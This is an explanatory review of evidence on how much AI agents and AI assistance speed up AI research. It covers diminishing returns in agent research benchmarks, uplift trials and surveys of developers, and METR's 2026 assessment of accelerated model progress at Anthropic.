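There is some evidence of a sharp limit on what agents can do. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that current agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so there are few tasks that an agent can do only at a higher cost than a person. If this is right, extra spending on an agent soon stops helping.

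METR's curves only partly fit Cunningham and Shetty's model. They flatten, but the newest AI models kept gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. If agents' reach had a fixed limit, later doublings would soon have added almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty also acknowledge that their model leaves out agents that help people work faster, human discoveries that create new openings for agents, and shortages of compute for experiments.

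### How much more spending helps on other research tasks

An agent can also stall because it loses track of its work. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five highly rated conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept the data, the tests and the older methods it had competed against. Each run gave an agent 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a method that beat the older ones.

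With GPT-5, the agent succeeded in one of 15 runs, and that run beat the original paper's method. Progress typically stopped after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve. The agent spent much of the extra time retrying and debugging similar experiments, and the long history of earlier work seemed to make it harder for the agent to keep track.

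Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the core idea of the original paper, it still failed to beat the older methods on most tasks because it couldn't carry the idea out well enough, so a shortage of ideas was probably not the main obstacle. Better hardware may not solve this. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write 117 computer-science papers, none of which met the standard of a leading venue. Poor experiments were the main weakness, and tests on a more powerful chip ruled out compute as the bottleneck.

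A much larger set of experiments lets an analyst fit a formula for diminishing returns. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents completed in 27 days. The agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed models to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Li described the best score after N experiments as:

best score = a − b · N^(−c)

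Here a is the limit that the score approaches, and b · N^(−c) is the remaining gap. The exponent c determines how quickly the gap closes. For the 3,003 experiments that followed the last major bug fix, Li estimated that c was 0.11. Ten times as many experiments then leave this fraction of the gap:

10^(−0.11) = 0.78

Running ten times as many experiments shrinks the gap by about 22 percent, and running a hundred times as many shrinks it by 40 percent. Halving it would take about 545 times as many. Starting from 3,003 experiments, that is 1.6 million, which would take more than eleven years at the campaign's average pace.

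The agents found a good model design early, which left little room for later gains, so their low exponent doesn't necessarily mean that they searched badly. A random search had a much higher exponent of 0.77, but its best score after 50 experiments was 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. It also approached a lower limit, 0.976 instead of 0.994.

The exponent also depends on where the limit lies. Between 50 and 500 experiments, the agents' best score rose from 0.9852 to 0.9901, which closed 56 percent of the gap to 0.994 but only 33 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Both figures exceed the 22 percent that the fitted exponent implies, so the formula fits the whole search better than this early part. Because the score has a ceiling, c isn't an estimate of β or r.

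Over the full campaign the exponent was 0.34, but much of the improvement it measures came from people fixing bugs. The software had ignored some of the agents' choices or tested models incorrectly for thousands of experiments, and the agents kept proposing new designs without noticing. A few days of human debugging produced the largest jumps in the score, and running more experiments would have done little to solve these problems.

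Spending on more careful thought can help more than spending on repeated trials. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research projects, each with its own method for training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours on one chip to improve each method. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test the agent couldn't access. On their scale, a useless model scores 0, the project's original algorithm 0.1, and the best possible result 1.0.

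Across 290 attempts, the mean score was 0.166. The original algorithm scores 0.9 below the best possible result, and the average attempt closed about 7 percent of that gap. Claude Opus 5, the best system, averaged 0.250 and closed about 17 percent. In 124 attempts, the agent scored lower than the original algorithm. However, the best possible score is sometimes unreachable, and on one task it would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues didn't test human researchers, so the low average doesn't show that people would do better.

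The study's three versions of GPT-5.6 allow a rough estimate of the returns to more reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting, a typical attempt cost $1.69 and the mean score was 0.094, slightly worse than the original algorithms. At the highest, an attempt cost $34.60 and the mean score was 0.204. Spending about twenty times as much therefore took the agents from no improvement to closing about 12 percent of the distance.

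Much of this gain seems to come from agents attempting more ambitious changes. Across the systems that Chi and colleagues analysed, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns, for example by giving it a different objective, rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 64 percent at the highest. The others changed only things like the length of training or the learning rate. Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, although stronger systems were also more likely to try such changes. More reasoning didn't help every model. Opus 5's score fell from 0.288 at its medium setting to 0.225 at its highest.

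### Longer runs with stronger models

Results from later in 2026 weaken the case that agents generally plateau early. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants can change the optimiser, a few settings and the model's starting values, but not its design. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus reduced the number of steps to 2,930, about 2 percent below the human baseline of 2,990. By August the human record was 2,600, though people may have used AI to reach it.

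In August Prime Intellect tested newer models without internet access. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, 690 more than the human record. The table shows how much of that gap each model closed in its best run, based on the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
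| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

All five kept improving long after the nine hours at which GPT-5 typically stalled in ResearchGym, but with diminishing returns. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.5 days, so its daily progress fell by almost 90%. It was still improving, though, and it made more progress in its first day than Opus 4.8 made in three.

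These agents had an easier start than METR's, because people had already shown that a much better method existed. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the techniques that worked best resembled published ones. Even without internet access, the models may have drawn some of these techniques from their training data. The results therefore show that stronger models can keep finding useful combinations of known ideas for days, but not that they can keep up with people at the frontier.

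The improvement seems to come mainly from the base models. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same contest with different scaffolds, and found that the choice of scaffold made little difference compared with the random variation between runs. Kimi K3 worked for 85.5 hours and set 19 successive records of its own. It wrote a tool for quickly screening ideas, but did about as well with a scaffold in which it built no such tool.

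Even a long flat stretch is weak evidence that an agent has finished improving. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected progress curves from 13 public sources and found long plateaus separated by sudden gains. They gave forecasting methods at most the first fifth of a run, and none predicted the rest better than assuming the score would stay the same.

Several runs of the same task were more informative than one. From the first fifth of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual gains. GPT-5.6 Sol's rankings became more accurate as it saw more runs. A laboratory could use such forecasts to decide where further spending on agents is likely to pay off, but it would first have to run each agent several times on each task.

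## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

METR's speedrun tests compared agents with people working separately, but most AI researchers now work with AI. Uplift studies try to measure how much faster this makes them by comparing the work people do with AI to the work they do, or think they would do, without it. Someone who uses AI to finish a normal day's work in half a day has an uplift of 2.

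Uplift measures how much AI raises research effort, while r measures how much algorithmic efficiency that effort yields. Because ideas get harder to find, a one-off rise in effort speeds up progress only for a while. Takeoff therefore depends on how much uplift increases from one generation of models to the next, which is the response of research effort to AI capability in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Even an accurate measurement of uplift can't show this increase if it is the only one.

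### The trial of early 2025

Early experiments found large gains from AI, but many used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server. Others counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase without getting any more work done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

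In this METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Since they had already defined the tasks, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

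Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The tools were much weaker then, only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and they knew their own code extremely well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five had contributed, many of them specific to this setting. The developers also thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, when they were working about 0.84 times as fast. This error is more important today than the slowdown, because most of the later evidence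 is people's beliefs about their own work.

### How selection biased the follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

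METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

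A simple example shows how much a few missing tasks can matter. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 4 percent less with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial finds a saving of 4 percent. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 49 percent. (The larger figure could be misleading too, because without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task.)

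One developer also completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and others had agents working on several things at once and found it hard to tell how long any one task had taken. Still, selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models speed up developers materially. The trial gives very little idea of how large the speedup is.

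METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and it is also considering having each developer use AI either for every task or for none. The second option would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the people who rely on AI.

### What workers report

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but people have to guess what they would have achieved without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about both the speed and the value of their work.

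AI can increase a researcher's speed much more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand, and works at normal speed the rest of the time. Repeating that week's work without AI would take 3.9 weeks, so the speed uplift is 3.9. But if the website is of little use, the researcher has contributed hardly more than in an ordinary week.

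The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to METR's three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. One question asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. On another, the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027.

METR has several reasons to think these answers are too high. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected. Seven people gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

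If people still overestimated their speed by as much as in the 2025 trial, a reported uplift of 2x would correspond to a true uplift of about 1.3x, and a reported 1.4x would mean no gain. But that trial is a weak basis for a correction because it had only 16 participants using older tools, and it measured time per task instead of value.

### The fourfold figure at Anthropic

Anthropic reported a larger figure in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a document describing the model and its safety tests). Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave more detail that June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company had polled 130 employees on its research teams in March, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much on the kinds of projects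 they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark find a large gain plausible but think the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-reports.

METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It wrote that the results provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the small sample of fewer than 20 respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but only because of other evidence.

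The Mythos poll had a much larger sample, but METR mainly recommended asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of asking employees about themselves.

The meaning of "four times" also matters, and Ryan Greenblatt sets out several possibilities in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI could be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. It could instead be as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Or the figure could mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even though some of that work wasn't worth doing by hand.

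Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were effectively working four times as fast at everything. His low-confidence guess is that they were working about 1.55 times as fast. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since an employee could honestly report a fourfold gain on particular projects while speeding up much less overall.

### Why a faster task doesn't speed up the whole job equally

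Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, it takes one hour, while the other work still takes four. The researcher then finishes the same work in five hours instead of eight, which is 8 / 5 = 1.6 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then:

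overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

When coding is half the work, even instant coding can only double the researcher's speed. But the formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A researcher who can code faster might write more code, for example by running more simple experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. A standard economic formula for this case, Cobb-Douglas, gives an overall speed-up of s^p. The table compares the two formulas when coding is half the work.

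| Coding becomes | Same mix of work | Researcher can use more code instead of other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 times as fast | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| instant | 2.0 | no limit |

Favaro and Clark report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because staff now produce so much more code. The same seems to be happening elsewhere. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A survey that asks developers only about their own output would miss these problems, which their colleagues often have to deal with.

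### Reading the eightfold rise in code

Favaro and Clark also report that the average Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. They say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure could imply for a researcher's whole output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of:

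8^0.5 = 2.83

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they must code about 23 times as fast to merge eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work, and uplift is 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding and need to be only about five times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.91. The two estimates are close partly by coincidence, and they would differ more if the increase in merged code were far from eightfold. Anthropic could narrow down the possibilities by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

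In this model, the mix of work can't have stayed completely fixed. If every research result needed as much code as before, even instant coding could at most double code output, because it would free only half the day. Either Anthropic's staff are using much more code for each result, or much of the extra code isn't contributing to research.

The assumption about the value of each line is the weakest. Some of the extra code is probably for low-stakes work, where AI helps most. Allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate of uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Also correcting for this lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also write code that is barely useful, or because working with AI is fun. Kwa has seen METR colleagues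 redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

Kwa still thinks uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. He points out that code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code probably explains little of the rise. AI may also help with work other than coding, which would raise the figure.

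Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. Uplift would then be about 1.6 by Kwa's formula, close to Greenblatt's guess. Rush also objects to drawing a strong conclusion from any single measure this early.

### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

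Even an accurate figure for researchers would overstate the effect on AI progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Greenblatt estimates the effect with a simple formula:

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent 0.55 reflects the contribution of labour to research, with compute for experiments held fixed. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which he assumes faster researchers don't affect. He is unsure of the exponent and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table shows how fast AI would progress with each exponent, relative to having no AI assistance.

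| Researchers' speed-up | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest estimate) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll, taken literally) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Anthropic agrees that progress speeds up by less than its researchers do, and gave the need for compute as a reason. In the Mythos system card, it estimated that AI had less than doubled the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would require about ten times the reported uplift, or roughly a 40-fold uplift. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that estimate if uplift means doing everything faster. He thinks a speed-up of about fivefold would be enough. His formula would match Anthropic's estimate only with an exponent of about 0.25, a little below his plausible range. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so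 outsiders can't tell whether the company expects a severe shortage of compute or doesn't take its staff's answers literally.

Anthropic's experience with individual discoveries somewhat supports the second reading. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found the contributions were real, but smaller than they first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

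## The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

An evaluator with access to a company's records can measure how fast its models improve, which is closer to what takeoff forecasts need than the speed of people's work, which surveys and trials measure. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

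The pace at which models improve reflects the delays and wasted effort that self-reports tend to miss. But it is hard to tell whether AI doing research caused a speedup, because a company's models can also improve faster for other reasons.

METR's review took eleven weeks and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR didn't test the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it neither asked for nor received access to do so.

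Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders therefore have to take some of the conclusions on trust. Full publication might not have resolved the disagreement, since METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

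### Progress at about twice the earlier rate

The main public measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmark scores into one capability number. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, for both internal and public models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Brinsa notes that the records include the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so unreleased models can be placed on the same timeline as released ones.

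EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores now rise about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

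The range is wide partly because the estimate depends heavily on a few models and on where an analyst puts the break between the two trends. In April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported a 1.86-fold acceleration with the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold with the break at the next Opus model, released a few months later.

Including the scores of unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He finds that argument impossible to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

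METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. It thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding covers only tasks with clear answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on open-ended work.

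### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that if progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR had no decisive evidence for the figure, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. The main reasons for the estimate are redacted, so outsiders cannot check it.

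The public evidence supports the guess only indirectly. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI later became the main cause. But dprkay (2026) reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

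AI systems had also not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task on their own. If METR's guess is right, they achieved most of a doubling while people still directed the important work.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is relevant to the dispute about whether extra research labour is useful without extra compute. If labour and compute were strong complements, a shortage of experiments should already be slowing Anthropic down. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the finding is weak public evidence in that dispute. The lack of bottlenecks could also mean only that Anthropic expects to buy enough chips.

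Anthropic's own estimate had been slightly lower. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

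A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Under the policy, as summarised in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. The company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" them.

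METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked this kind of case, in which AI speeds up research substantially before it can do all of it.

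### From doubled progress back to researchers' labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one input to progress. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps, working backwards from the doubling.

The first step separates algorithmic efficiency from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. Suppose efficiency normally supplies a share s of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Then:

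speed-up in efficiency growth = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / s

For a doubling of overall progress, this gives a 2.5-fold speedup in efficiency progress if efficiency supplies two thirds of normal progress, and a threefold speedup if it supplies half. These figures match Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI. If training compute had also started growing faster, efficiency would account for less of the acceleration, but METR rules that out.

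This step also assumes that when benchmark scores rise twice as fast, effective compute grows twice as fast. But a one-point gain on the ECI does not correspond to a fixed increase in compute. If points have become easier to gain, for example because developers now train more directly for the kinds of task in the index, then effective compute growth has sped up by less than score growth.

The second step allows for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute stays on its old path. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, efficiency growth then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise with the square of the speed-up:

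labour uplift = (speed-up in efficiency growth)²

A speed-up of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. The answer depends heavily on METR's starting figure. The table below applies both steps to each estimate, assuming that efficiency accounts for two thirds of normal progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in efficiency growth | Labour uplift needed |
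|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 3.9 | 15 |

At the bottom of this range, even the modest uplift that Ryan Greenblatt estimated in the spring would be more than enough.

The assumption of equal weights matters about as much. If w is the exponent on labour, the uplift is the speed-up raised to the power 1/w. The next table uses the exponents Greenblatt finds plausible, along with Cotra's.

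| Exponent on labour | Efficiency growth twice as fast | Efficiency growth three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's main value) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

If labour and experiment compute are strong complements, there may be no labour uplift large enough to produce this acceleration. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort. So if AI labour alone made efficiency grow two to three times as fast, that would be evidence against such strong complementarity.

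The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra accordingly raises her estimate of the uplift needed now from between 4 and 9 to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

The research production law offers a rough check on the tenfold figure. Assume that efficiency used to triple each year, that λ and β are both 1 (so r = 1), and that labour and experiment compute have equal weight. If efficiency has been growing m times as fast as before for T years, it is now 3^((m−1)·T) times higher than it would otherwise have been, and further gains are harder to find by the same factor. Then:

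labour uplift = [m · 3^((m−1)·T)]²

With m = 2, the uplift needed is 4 at first, 10 after five months and 12 after six. With m = 3, it starts at 9 and reaches 81 after six months, which is far more than anyone at Anthropic reports. If β were 0.5, and r therefore 2, the six-month figures would fall from 12 to 7 and from 81 to 27.

Cotra's tenfold estimate thus fits a doubling of efficiency growth much better than a tripling. But doubling efficiency growth makes overall progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. For AI labour alone to have doubled the pace of overall progress for half a year, either the uplift must be well above 10 or the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising more slowly than r = 1 implies.

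### Whether staff really work ten times as fast

Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean the equivalent of every researcher thinking, reading, talking and coding ten times faster, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. That would be worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

She notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at a factor of about 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure comes from polls on the company's Slack, and EconoTimes describes 12 as the top of the range of answers. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. As with the earlier fourfold figure, it is also unclear what kind of speed-up staff had in mind.

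Amdahl's law is another reason for caution. If the mix of work stays the same, a tenfold overall speed-up requires AI to speed up more than 90 percent of the work, and to make that part almost instant if the share is close to 90 percent. Such a speed-up is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI had not yet handled a major training task by itself. A change in the mix of work could relax this limit, but running more experiments also takes more compute.

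Anthropic had estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40. If that was right, an uplift of 12 can't explain the acceleration that METR measured, and something else must have contributed. If AI did cause most of the acceleration, the April estimate greatly understated how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster.

### The role of compute for experiments

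METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably increased its compute for experiments a great deal. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip for experiments becomes more useful and a sensible company would give them more. One researcher METR interviewed said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said that ideas and compute are the only remaining bottlenecks.

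Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, progress speeds up K-fold. AI accounts for 55 percent of that speedup and compute for 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in these proportions gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute. The remaining 20 percent is due to other causes.

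The same reasoning lowers Cotra's estimate. If research compute rose in step with labour, efficiency could grow two to three times as fast with a labour uplift of only 2 to 3, instead of 4 to 9, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to the uplift of about 2.5 that Thomas Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output in the summer.

Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that Anthropic can get more compute at a constant cost, but it has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company would add less compute and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. He also suggests that METR may have credited the additional experiments to AI because they would not have been worthwhile without it. That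 is a reasonable way to assign causes, but it makes the 80 percent figure a poor guide to what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Compute records could resolve much of this. One of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is how a company divides its compute between uses.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

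Anthropic's acceleration may instead reflect a change that OpenAI went through earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of notes, points out that the industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Most of the speedup came from OpenAI, which had started training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it.

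Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, when OpenAI's did. They sped up in late 2025, by a similar factor, and then also followed a new straight line. Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. If a new training method can double a company's pace for more than a year, one may have done the same for Anthropic later. The industry's pace hasn't doubled twice, as it might have if automation had added to the earlier change.

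This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 and the lower estimate of 1.4 when other developers are included. METR warned that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in the past could have inflated its estimate. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the 80 percent figure, unless the redacted evidence is weaker than METR thinks. It is also possible that new training methods started the acceleration and AI assistance kept it going as the gains from those methods ran out.

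Part of the apparent change in pace may also have been a single jump. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A large one-off gain at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well, and delaying the change of trend by ten weeks raised the figure to 1.69. A jump alone did not fit. dprkay tentatively concludes that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That would be more consistent with a feedback loop than a sudden doubling in October 2025 would, but the scores' margins of error are too large to tell the two apart with any confidence.

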